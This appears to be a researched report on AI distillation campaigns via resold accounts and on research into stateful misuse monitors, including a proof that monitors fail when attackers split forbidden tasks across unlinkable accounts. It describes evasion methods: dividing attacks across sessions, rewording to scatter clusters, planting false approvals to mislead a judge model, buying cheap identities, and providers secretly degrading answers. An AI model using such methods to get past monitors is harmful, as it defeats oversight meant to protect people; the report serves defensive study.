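| Accounts that behave in step | One program distributing requests | Colleagues with scheduled jobs |
| A sudden change in identifying metadata | An account that has changed hands | Someone who has moved or bought a new computer |

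The advisory also suggests comparing use through subscriptions with use through the API, the connection that programs use to reach a model. Subscribers typically pay a flat fee, while API customers pay for what they use, so a reseller gains by getting as much use as possible from each subscription. The comparison can reveal resale without showing what the customers wanted. The agencies want stronger identity checks on account holders and ask model companies, cloud platforms and routing services to compare what they see.

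The agencies' most unusual recommendation is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A provider can limit the depth of the reasoning, vary the style, reach a correct answer by a different route, or switch the customer to a weaker model. A customer that doesn't notice wastes money on poor training data instead of opening new accounts. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also want safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told about such changes.

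Quietly giving worse answers could work well against a campaign that a provider has confirmed, but it is much riskier as a response to suspicion. If a provider blocks an honest customer, the customer can complain, and the provider can use complaints to estimate its false-positive rate. A customer who gets worse answers may just conclude that the model isn't very good, so the provider can't estimate that rate from complaints. SecureWorld notes that every heavy user now has reason to wonder whether their answers have been made worse.

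The secrecy may also fail to fool its targets. The advisory says the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, but few ordinary customers would run such checks. A provider could reduce the harm by first making changes that leave the answer just as useful, such as varying the style, and switching to a weaker model only after a person has reviewed the evidence.

### How much rests on the accusers' word

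Independent researchers have established that many relays exist and that people in China use them. The claims about which companies ran distillation campaigns rest mostly on statements by the providers and the US government. Anthropic published totals and a description of its methods, but not the records outsiders would need to check them. It competes with the companies it accused, and in the same post it argued for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported.

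The advisory has the backing of three agencies and names three more companies than the earlier disclosures. But it isn't fully independent of them, because it repeats some of their claims, such as that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence for its statement that the Chinese government was probably aware.

Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used American models, including GPT-5, to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until August of that year. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, or may have merged two periods. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, but an advisory meant to support such serious accusations should have got its dates right.

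The benefit to the accused companies is even harder to measure. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It says that even if the three companies had split the total, each share would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens thought to have gone into one stage of R1's training. But they didn't split it evenly. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 figure. The comparison holds for Moonshot and MiniMax, and using DeepSeek's July total would change the result for DeepSeek.

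Neither Anthropic's February post nor CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* includes a reply from the accused companies. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and takes this as a hint that they depend on distillation. That reading is plausible, but Wang doesn't work for any of the six companies, and it is unclear from the remark which shortcuts he meant.

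American companies have also trained on output from rivals' models. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American*. His admission has no bearing on whether Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts.

### Bans, sanctions and prices

Companies were closing accounts well before the February disclosure. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In early 2025, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. After its investigation, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudulent customers had exploited most. The 12.1 million exchanges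 in July took place five months after the February disclosure.

In June CNAS proposed acting against the relay operators. The Commerce Department could add them to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, and the Treasury could impose sanctions. CNAS conceded that listing the operators might not stop American companies from answering a relay's requests, because Commerce didn't then treat API access as a controlled export. Ten days later Commerce did treat it as one, in its short-lived order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

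The trade was still operating openly in late November. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude, ChatGPT and other American models. They advertise publicly, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. Feldman argues that Washington has the tools to go after such resellers. Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, says in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) that cryptocurrency also helps the market function.

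The warnings and account bans since July haven't closed the market, though they may have made it more expensive. CNAS found a relay operator that lists banned accounts as a normal business expense. A ban matters to such a seller only if replacing the account costs more than the account earned before the provider found it. Faster detection reduces those earnings, and stricter identity checks make replacing the account more expensive.

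## Monitors that compare requests across accounts

A provider has to link the parts of a split task before it has answered all of them, because banning an account doesn't take back the answers already given. Researchers have begun to build stateful monitors, software that evaluates each request together with earlier ones.

### What one conversation shows

In 2025, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations. Their software divided the operation into small jobs, such as mapping a system or checking whether login details worked, and gave them to separate sessions. A system administrator might routinely ask for either of these. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic later pieced the operation together from evidence in different sessions.

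A standard monitor scores one conversation at a time, so it can identify the session that checks login details only as a login check. A more capable monitor with the same limit would help only a little, because the missing evidence is in other users' conversations.

To measure the gap, Brown and colleagues built a test attack in which one model plans a hacking exercise and sends the parts to separate sessions of a stronger model, presented as ordinary engineering work. Their standard monitor detected essentially every attack that stayed inside one conversation, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent per session. In a separate comparison, at what they call modest false-positive rates, it detected the distributed attack only 20 per cent of the time. The distributed attack could also take more than twice as many actions before the monitor flagged it, enough to complete nearly the whole break-in.

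The planning model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten hard exercises alone but about 37 per cent with disguised help from GPT-5.2. GLM-5, a much better planner, solved 90 per cent with or without disguised help. At least on these exercises, splitting helped only an attacker whose own model was far weaker than the monitored model.

### From one request to a verdict

Suppose three accounts are working on the same break-in. One has asked for a map of a company's servers, another has had login details checked, and the third now asks for a summary of a database.

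In the monitor that Brown and colleagues designed, a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, first reads the third account's conversation so far and rates how suspicious it is from 0 to 1. Suppose it gives a score of 0.5, which is too low to justify refusing the request.

A second program turns the conversation into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Conversations about similar things get similar vectors even if they share few words. The design assumes that the pieces of an attack will somewhat resemble each other because they all serve one objective, even if the attacker makes each piece look unremarkable.

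The monitor then looks for the nearest cluster of earlier conversations, from any account. Each cluster has a centroid, roughly the average of its members' vectors. To measure how well the new vector matches a centroid, the monitor multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. If even the best match falls below a threshold, the conversation starts a new cluster. Otherwise, it joins the nearest cluster, and that cluster's centroid moves slightly towards the new vector.

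Each cluster has a store of its most suspicious conversations, sorted by score and without duplicates. If all three accounts are in the same cluster, its store might now contain conversations with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5.

A language model reviews the cluster in either of two situations. The new request may have a high score that still falls short of a refusal, or the cluster may have built up enough evidence from other sessions. To test for the latter, the monitor adds up the highest few scores and checks that the total passes a threshold and that enough of the entries are suspicious individually. Suppose it needs three entries above 0.3 and a total of at least 1.2. The three accounts total 1.4, so they trigger a review, although none of them would have done so alone. (These thresholds are invented. The researchers tuned the real ones on separate data.)

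The reviewing model reads the most suspicious entries, each labelled with its session, and answers "allow" or "deny". Its instructions are to treat a pattern that recurs in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one, and not to deny a request merely for mentioning vulnerabilities or software patches. If it denies this request, the third account doesn't get its summary, but the other two keep what they already have.

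### Why clusters make this affordable

Suppose the provider has a million stored conversations. Sorting them all again whenever a request arrives would take about 500 billion comparisons, one for each pair. Comparing the new request with each stored conversation takes a million. If the million conversations fall into 5,000 clusters, comparing the request with each cluster's centroid takes 5,000.

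The other saving is that the reviewing model reads very little. About 99 per cent of requests take barely longer than they would with a standard monitor, and the rest wait for the review. Legitimate security work probably makes up much of the remaining 1 per cent, because it tends to score higher than other work.

A simpler design gives the entire log to a model that can read very long texts, but this model can miss attacks spread across sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a model that judged each session alone, a model that read every message in order, and a model that read only the 50 most suspicious fragments. The test had two sets of attacks, and in the harder one a program had reworded messages to make the attacks less visible within any single session. On that set, the first two designs lost about half their recall (the share of attacks they caught),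 while the third kept its recall. The second model missed attacks even though the entire log fitted easily within its length limit.

This suggests that the cheaper design may also be more accurate. But Azarafrooz works for a security company, Intrinsec AI, and the test was small. Each set had 54 scenarios, and only 12 in the harder set could not be detected from any single session. Claude models also did all the judging.

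### What the experiment found

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks among records of harmless coding agents and web chats. The tasks were published security exercises, which the researchers used as realistic examples of forbidden requests, though they don't think providers should refuse them. They repeated the test five times with new harmless conversations, which outnumbered the harmful ones by 10 to 1 or 100 to 1. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused any request in it.

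| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Attacks the stateful monitor caught | Harmless conversations it interrupted | Standard monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | Caught 75.0% at a false-positive rate of 2.72% |
| 100 (cautious setting) | 65.8% | 1.47% | Caught 55% at the same false-positive rate |
| 100 (sensitive setting) | 85.0% | 4.30% | Needed a false-positive rate of 9.01% to catch as many |

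At the sensitive setting, both monitors caught 85 per cent of attacks, but the stateful one interrupted fewer than half as many honest conversations.

The sensitive setting also caught attacks about 30 per cent earlier. By the paper's measure of the slowest detections, it caught them after 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3 per cent of attacks. A missed attack counts as detected at the end, so some of that gain comes from missing fewer attacks.

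The researchers report that the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows, though their published results show the drop in accuracy more clearly than the narrowing. With ten times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, the monitor could catch more than 80 per cent of attacks while interrupting about 3 per cent of honest conversations. With a hundred times as much, it had to interrupt 4.3 per cent. Its lead over the standard monitor was 6 to 12 percentage points at 10 to 1 and about 11 at 100 to 1, but these leads are at different false-positive rates, so they can't show how fast the advantage shrinks. The ratio at a large provider would also be far higher than 100 to 1.

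### Two months of attempts to beat it

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see the scores and the clusters, which a real attacker couldn't see. They found that changing the wording could scatter one attack across neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in the stores too long and caused false alarms. In the final design, the monitor assigns each request to several related clusters and cleans and sorts the stores.

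The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People who attempt them tend to reuse versions of the same text under new user IDs, so the reviewing model receives several variants together. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but adding more history from the same conversation soon stopped helping.

Some testers tried to mislead the reviewing model by planting false approvals in the text it would read. The monitor detected these attempts in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82 per cent. Any monitor that uses a language model as a judge can be misled by the text it reads, and comparing sessions may make this problem worse. Azarafrooz warns that messages that are harmless in their own sessions can form an instruction to the monitor when it reads them together.

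Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence and finish part of the job.

### Monitoring one user, or ignoring users altogether

A provider that trusts its account records can limit the comparison to one user's conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach a year earlier. It first measured how well a detector can identify misuse from a single prompt, using AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Meta's filter model, Llama Guard, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of divided questions. Training it on examples of the same splitting attack raised the 0.60 to 0.76.

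For each user, the researchers then kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. A simpler version that kept only the latest prompts was easy to defeat, because a run of harmless questions pushed the harmful ones out. Keeping the most suspicious prompts prevents this, though mixing in many harmless questions still raised the false-positive rate considerably. Heavy users may also be wrongly flagged more often, since the worst 30 of 10,000 harmless questions will look more suspicious than the worst 30 of 50. The test used histories of at most 400 prompts.

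Even a complete record of one person's questions may not reveal their purpose. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A hobby shooter could easily ask the same questions.

This method also fails if the user changes accounts, as the researchers acknowledge. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the opposite, that the provider can learn nothing from account details. Its system, also called TwinGate, makes two vectors for every request, one of which represents the request's literal meaning. If a new request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate gives it the same decision, so a harmless question doesn't raise an alarm just because many people ask it.

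The other vector comes from a model that the researchers trained to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together, even when they seem unrelated. Their data covered more than 8,600 such goals. TwinGate blocks a new request if its second vector is close enough to that of any one earlier request. It blocked at least one piece of more than 76 per cent of the goals that weren't in its training data. In one test the first block came, on average, at request 2.65, so an attacker would typically have one or two answers by then.

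TwinGate's false-positive rate was below 0.2 per cent per request, while the clustering monitor's was 1.47 to 4.30 per cent per conversation at 100 to 1, so the two rates are not directly comparable. If TwinGate's errors fell at random, an agent that sent 50 honest requests would have up to a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block.

TwinGate is also fast because its models are small. On four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, nearly ten times as many as the filters the researchers compared it with. Memory is more of a constraint. One processor can hold about six million requests, so at 1,000 requests per second it would fill up in 100 minutes, and a patient attacker can wait longer than that. The researchers therefore merge similar old entries, and TwinGate stayed accurate when it had room for only a quarter of the traffic. Bowen Sun led this work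 and the later paper in which Sun and colleagues proved that such monitors have a limit and found that it applied to all ten policies they tested.

A monitor also has to raise the alarm at a useful moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated conversations in which an AI agent works for a user. Each configuration read one conversation at a time, so the study didn't test comparison across accounts. In every harmful conversation, the researchers marked a window from when the agent first committed to something harmful until it carried out the goal. A monitor got credit only if its first alarm fell inside that window.

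The best configurations distinguished harmful divided tasks from harmless ones well, with an AUC of about 0.95. Yet those that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm inside the window in only 33 to 50 per cent of harmful cases. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early alarm may still prevent the harm, but it gives a reviewer little evidence of wrongdoing. One model wrote all the conversations and simulated the tools, and language models chose where the windows started for the divided tasks, so the exact percentages may not hold for real traffic.

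### Twenty true alarms among 50,000 false ones

Because attackers are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can flag far more innocent sessions than malicious ones. Suppose a provider has one million sessions, of which 100 belong to a single campaign. If its monitor catches 20 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it flags 20 sessions from the campaign and 49,995 others.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.20 = 20
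- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.05 = 49,995

Only about one alarm in 2,500 is true. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the provider needs more than 8,000 hours to find 20 sessions, which is a year's work for four to five people.

Catching more of the campaign barely helps. Even if the control caught all 100 sessions, only about one alarm in 500 would be true. Reducing false alarms matters much more. If the control caught 20 sessions, it could wrongly flag only 20 honest sessions, or one in 50,000, for half of its alarms to be true. TwinGate has the lowest published false-alarm rate of the monitors described here, with a ceiling of 0.2 per cent, or one in 500, counted per request rather than per session.

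The same problem appears in the clustering experiment, even though attacks were much more common there. One of its streams could contain 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. A false-positive rate of 4.30 per cent would interrupt about 1,170 harmless conversations, more than four times the number of harmful ones.

### What grouping changes

Now suppose the provider sorts its million sessions into 10,000 groups of 100, and the entire campaign lands in one group. The control flags sessions at the same rates as before, so an honest group gets 5 flags on average and the campaign's group gets 20. The provider reviews only groups with at least 15 flags. The campaign's group has about a 92 per cent chance of reaching 15, and if false alarms fall at random, only one or two honest groups will reach it. Reviewers therefore open two or three groups instead of 50,000 sessions.

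Real traffic won't separate into groups this cleanly. If the campaign is spread evenly over five groups, each contains 20 of its sessions and 80 honest ones, and gets about 8 flags. That is well below 15, so reviewers will probably see none of the campaign.

False alarms are also concentrated in certain groups. Clustering by subject puts penetration testers together, and if the control flags 20 per cent of their honest sessions, their group looks the same as the campaign. A class of security students working through the same exercise would produce the repetition across sessions that the reviewing model treats as strong evidence. If the provider misjudges a group, it may block a hundred people at once.

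The text alone seldom shows whether the sessions serve the same principal. To find out, a reviewer still needs account records, such as the shared payment methods in the distillation case, and the authority to question customers.

In the clustering monitor, the reviewing model refuses requests without human approval. This is reasonable for a single answer, because the provider can apologize and release it later if the refusal was a mistake. A person should approve any decision to close an account.

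Human reviews also let a provider estimate how many of a live monitor's alarms are false, which it otherwise would not know. The researchers could calculate recall and false-positive rates because they had planted the attacks themselves, but nobody knows how many campaigns there are in real traffic. Anthropic's Clio tool groups millions of conversation snippets and can reveal coordinated abuse, but as Brown and colleagues noted in 2025, its developers published no figures for how well it does this. A provider could estimate how many campaigns its monitor misses by planting tests like the ministry's.

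### Reading everyone's requests

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A standard monitor flags a customer because of what she typed. A stateful monitor is more intrusive because it also compares her requests with those of other users. A journalist who asks about malware for an article may have her conversation reviewed because strangers asked similar questions that week.

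Stateful monitoring affects privacy more than the scanning that providers' software already does on every request. A scanner can discard a request as soon as it has scored it, but a stateful monitor has to store data from past requests, and it works better the longer it keeps that data. Even Sun and colleagues write in the TwinGate paper that storing such data indefinitely violates privacy principles. Under contracts that forbid data retention, the provider can't compare requests at all.

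A monitor could store less data. TwinGate, for example, keeps vectors and decisions and doesn't need the text of old requests. This protects users from someone casually reading the database, but the vectors still record what each request was about, which is why the monitor can use them. The clustering monitor also has to store text, at least for suspicious conversations, because a model reviews it. The stored text is therefore likely to come from people with sensitive jobs, such as security researchers.

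Comparing requests across accounts is easiest to justify for restricted systems. A firm that applies for Red Team Access normally accepts data retention and human review in return for an unusually dangerous tool. A student with an ordinary chatbot account has made no such agreement. Providers could reasonably start by comparing requests for their most restricted models, and extend the practice to public models only for the most serious kinds of harm.

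Monitors could also use codes in place of names to keep people's identities separate from records of their activity. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for a national identity system for AI agents in China. One agency holds people's identities without knowing which agents are theirs, and another holds the links without the names. A curious employee at either agency, or someone who stole its data, couldn't connect a person to an agent. Companies that deal with the agents see only pseudonyms.

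This protects people against one dishonest agency but not against two that cooperate, and both agencies belong to the same state. It also can't hide a name that someone types into a request. The design gives each person a different reference in each service so that nobody can combine their records. That would also prevent two AI companies from discovering that the same person had sent each of them half of a task.

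## Why monitoring fails when identities cannot be linked

If a provider can't tell that two requests come from the same person, its monitor has to rely on what the requests contain. The clustering monitor and TwinGate both do this, assuming that pieces of one attack resemble each other. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues published a proof that no monitor can work well this way when honest people ask for the same pieces.

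*LLM Censorship* (2023) had already described "mosaic prompts", in which a user collects permissible answers and combines them into something the model would have withheld. It concluded that filtering a model's output is futile against such prompts. Sun and colleagues later calculated how many honest requests a provider has to refuse to stop a given share of attacks.

### What the argument assumes

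The argument has three premises.

1. Honest users also ask for every piece of the forbidden task, for reasons of their own.
2. The provider sees all the requests and knows which linkable group each one belongs to.
3. The provider doesn't see who pools the answers, and an attacker can send any request through an identity that the provider can't connect to earlier ones.

In every other respect, Sun and colleagues assume an ideal defender, one that remembers every request, has unlimited computing power and can look up exactly which pieces of which forbidden tasks each request would supply. No real provider has this information, and Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can know the full set of harmful goals in advance. But a real monitor that works from the same record with less help can't do better, so any limit on the ideal defender applies to that monitor too.

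### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a forbidden program needs three functions, which read a certain file format, send data over a network and run a job every hour. One afternoon, three accounts each ask for a different one. The accounts could all belong to one person, who joins the answers into the program, or they could belong to a student, a web developer and an office IT manager who never meet. The accounts, wording and times would be the same in either case.

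A monitor given the same record makes the same decisions, even if it decides partly at random, as long as its random draws are also the same. If it allows all three requests, the provider has supplied a forbidden program in the first world and helped three people with their work in the second. If it blocks all three, nobody gets the program, but the provider still can't tell which world it is in, and in the second it has needlessly turned away three honest people.

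Analysing the record more cleverly doesn't help, because the record is the same in both worlds. The provider could score the requests, turn them into vectors, or have the model draft an answer and inspect the draft before sending it, but the results would also be the same in both. Sun and colleagues prove this for any signal the provider computes from the record, even if the monitor keeps training on the traffic as it arrives.

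The proof is simple and shows only that the provider can't be certain, but providers often act on good guesses. If three strangers hardly ever asked for those three functions on the same afternoon, a provider that saw all three requests could guess that one person had sent them, and it would usually be right. Sun and colleagues need a stronger assumption to show that guessing has serious drawbacks.

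### The price of stopping one attempt

The stronger assumption is that the attacker's request for a piece looks just like the honest requests for it. If ten honest people and one attacker ask for the same function, a monitor reading the record has no reason to suspect any one of the eleven more than the others. For now, we also assume that the attacker gets only one attempt at each piece and that no two tasks share a piece.

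Suppose honest people make ten requests for the file function, four for the network function and 25 for the hourly job. Withholding any one piece stops the attack, so the provider can refuse the fewest honest requests, four, by denying everyone the network function. A provider willing to refuse only one honest request on average could do this at random a quarter of the time. The attacker would then succeed three times out of four.

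A provider doesn't know which forbidden task an attacker is working on, so it has to cover all of them. The general result is:

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the number of honest requests for these pieces that the provider expects to refuse during one attack campaign. D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every task. D equals the number of honest requests for the piece of each task that honest users request least often, added up across all tasks. Attack success is the attacker's chance of completing the task that the provider protects least.

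No policy based on the record can do better than this. A provider can match it by tossing one weighted coin for the whole campaign. If the coin lands heads, the provider withholds the piece of every task that it loses least by withholding. Tossing a separate coin for each task would protect any single task equally well, but it would give an attacker who needs only one of the tasks a better chance of success.

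In the simplest case that Sun and colleagues work through, 91 tasks are made of 365 pieces, with one honest request for each piece. Stopping a task means refusing at least one honest request, so D is 91. Stopping every attack therefore means refusing 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 24.9 per cent. If the provider caps refusals at 1 per cent of honest requests, B is 3.65 and attack success is 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96 per cent.

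The full set of 11,393 honest requests has between 10 and 53 for each piece. For this set, D is 1,998, so stopping every attack means blocking 17.5 per cent of the honest requests. Capping blocked honest requests at 1 per cent leaves attack success at about 94 per cent. Multiplying the number of honest requests for every piece by the same factor changes neither percentage, because B and D grow by that factor too.

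A provider can refuse fewer honest requests by disrupting only some of the tasks. Disrupting the quarter of tasks that require the fewest such refusals means refusing only 2.2 per cent of honest requests. The percentage also falls if tasks share pieces, since one refusal can then disrupt several tasks. But even with 80 per cent of the pieces shared, disrupting every task means refusing 13.4 per cent of honest requests.

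### Familiar customers and second attempts

A provider does much better if it can recognise its honest customers. Suppose a university course has asked for the network function every week for a year through one account, and the attacker asks for it through an account opened this morning. The provider can keep serving the course and refuse the function to new accounts.

In the best case that Sun and colleagues tested, a rule like this stopped every one-attempt attack but also stopped about 0.8 per cent of matching honest requests. That share was 17.5 per cent when each honest user also looked new, entirely because the honest requests were grouped differently.

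Real traffic probably lies in between. Sun and colleagues tried 800 random ways of dividing the honest requests among groups, with a 1 per cent cap. Median attack success was 80 per cent, and in nine out of ten cases it was between 36 and 91 per cent.

Even when the rule works, it puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) described the same problem in online communities. Where anyone can easily get a new name, cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members.

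Second attempts remove most of the benefit. To keep a piece from an attacker who returns, the provider has to refuse it every time. It must also keep refusing the honest people it can't tell apart from the attacker, and each refusal counts towards the cap. When honest users look as new as the attacker, the formula becomes:

attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β)))

R is the number of attempts allowed per piece, β is the share of honest requests that the provider refuses, and d is D divided by the number of honest users' original requests. In the case with 365 requests, d is 0.249. With a 1 per cent cap, the attack succeeds 96.0 per cent of the time with one attempt per piece and 99.2 per cent with five. In the best case for familiar customers, the success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37 per cent with two and 92 per cent with sixteen.

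This increase depends on what the provider counts. In Sun and colleagues' second formula, the number of attempts makes no difference, because the provider counts each honest user once, and only if that user never gets an answer. A provider that cares more about people than about individual refusals could therefore resist repeated attempts, but only by permanently denying a piece to some honest users.

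Attackers also learn from each decision what gets through, while the provider never learns whether a refusal was correct. In the simulations, attackers who adapted to refusals typically succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for those who didn't.

### Ten policies against 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues then tested actual monitors. They wrote 500 programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose, to be run only in a sealed test environment. They used nine to develop the procedure and kept each of the others only if it met their three conditions for a malicious split request in trials with real models. Of these 491 tasks, 262 qualified. In the rest, either the pieces or the assembled program failed testing, even though nobody was trying to stop the attack.

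The main set contains the 91 tasks for which the researchers could assemble at least ten honest requests for each piece. An honest request counted only if its answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the attacker's request. Without changing any text, the researchers rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so that a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising an attacker's wording.

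A policy was usable only if it refused at most 1 per cent of matching honest requests and at most 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests, which came from real chatbot conversations. One of the ten policies had no defence. Another had an exact map from every request to the piece it supplies, which no real monitor would have. The table gives results for one attempt on 21 held-back tasks from the main set and on 11 task families that were new to the monitors.

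| Policy | Attack success, main set | Matching honest requests refused | Attack success, new families | Matching honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a filter model | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
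| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with a list of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge with neutral notes on each request | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching against known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact map, one ledger for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Ideal observer who sees the pooling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the main set, the best usable policy stopped only 2.4 per cent of attacks. On the new families, every usable policy let at least 99 per cent of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them on the second. Some of these failures were due to badly placed thresholds, which the researchers had fixed beforehand on other tasks. But even with the best possible thresholds for the new families, 96 per cent of attacks succeeded under a 1 per cent cap, and 60 per cent succeeded under a 10 per cent cap.

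The last two rows show that the monitor lacked information about who received each answer. The exact map identified what every request supplied, but the monitor could still stop all the attacks only by refusing more than a fifth of the matching honest requests. When it instead kept a separate ledger for each linkable group, it refused no honest requests but stopped no attacks. The ideal observer could also see who received each answer, so it could refuse only the request that would have completed an attacker's task.

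The working monitors were often good at recognising the pieces. Five of the eight scoring methods separated the pieces from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher. But the monitors could not separate the attacker from honest users who wanted the same piece. Across 1,381 settings tested on the new families, the median monitor refused the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as honest users' requests.

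The test of the individual monitors was not very fair, however. All the matching honest requests began with the same long block of background text. Four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters of each request, so they almost never reached the question. Those four also used a much smaller judge than Brown and colleagues used for the clustering monitor. TwinGate read less than 5 per cent of the typical request.

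Sun and colleagues found these problems themselves. When they deleted the background text and scored the requests again, the monitors still couldn't tell the attacker's requests from honest ones. A repaired TwinGate also blocked nothing within the two caps. TwinGate did far better when Sun and colleagues introduced it in April, but the August test used different tasks and added honest requests for exactly the same pieces. The theorem is still stronger evidence than the table's results for any one monitor.

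### An older result about identities

The third premise, that an attacker can pose as several customers, goes back to Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, which protect a file by storing copies on several members' computers. If one person poses as five members, all five copies may end up with that person. Douceur called this a Sybil attack and argued that it is always possible in practice unless a trusted authority vouches for members' identities.

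Without an authority, a network can test newcomers directly, for example by giving each a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. But someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If the tests take place at different times, that person can pass them one after another on the same computer and create any number of identities.

The network can also let existing members vouch for new ones. Once an attacker controls as many members as the network requires to vouch for a newcomer, those members can vouch for any number of false identities. For testing and vouching to work, everyone would need nearly equal resources and the whole network would have to test everyone at the same moment. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

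An AI provider can act as a central authority by demanding documents and refusing customers who don't have them, so Douceur's argument is most relevant to providers that ask for little more than an email address. But identity checks solve only part of the problem that Sun and colleagues describe. The two-worlds argument doesn't require anyone to use a false identity, and three friends with genuine passports can still pool their answers.

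### How realistic the premises are

The first premise is the hardest to test, because nobody knows how often honest users ask for the pieces of a real forbidden task. Models generated the honest requests in this study, and 98 per cent of those in the main set came from a single service. The study also used only programming exercises, in which a piece either works or doesn't.

Monitoring worked better when honest requests were scarce. With only one honest request for every attack request in the new families, the best usable policy held attackers' success to 40 per cent on the first attempt, although their success rose to 84 per cent within five attempts. Monitoring is much more likely to work when a task depends on something that hardly anyone else wants.

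The caps are also open to dispute. In one of the simulations, only 0.061 per cent of honest requests were for any of the pieces. To stop every attack, the monitor with the exact map and a single ledger refused about a quarter of these, or roughly one in 6,500 of all honest requests. Sun and colleagues object that counting unrelated traffic makes this figure look small without helping the people who are refused. The objection is reasonable, because those people might be security engineers who lose a quarter of the answers they need.

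For a catastrophic capability, a provider might reasonably accept that tradeoff. Anthropic already accepts a similar one by setting Fable 5's classifiers to block some harmless requests. But the exact map doesn't exist, and the simulation's 0.061 per cent isn't an estimate of real demand.

Assuming free retries is less realistic, since a provider can suspend an account after a refusal or make its owner wait for a human review. But these attacks need few requests. On the new families, a campaign took about 3.5 requests on average with no defence, and about 5.4 against the monitor that refused honest requests most often, so a small charge for each attempt would barely affect the attacker.

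Fresh identities are cheap where a phone number is the main check. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) cites average phone verification prices of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom between July 2024 and July 2025. The cost per account can be even lower because one number can often support several accounts. Using prices from 2013 and 2014, the paper calculates that assuming each account needs its own number overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

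The premise is much weaker for vetted access, because to get another Red Team Access account, an attacker would need another firm that could pass Anthropic's checks, or the help of one that already has access. Sharing resources between accounts can also expose an attacker. Maleki and colleagues note that if several accounts use the same phone number, a provider that can see the number can connect them.

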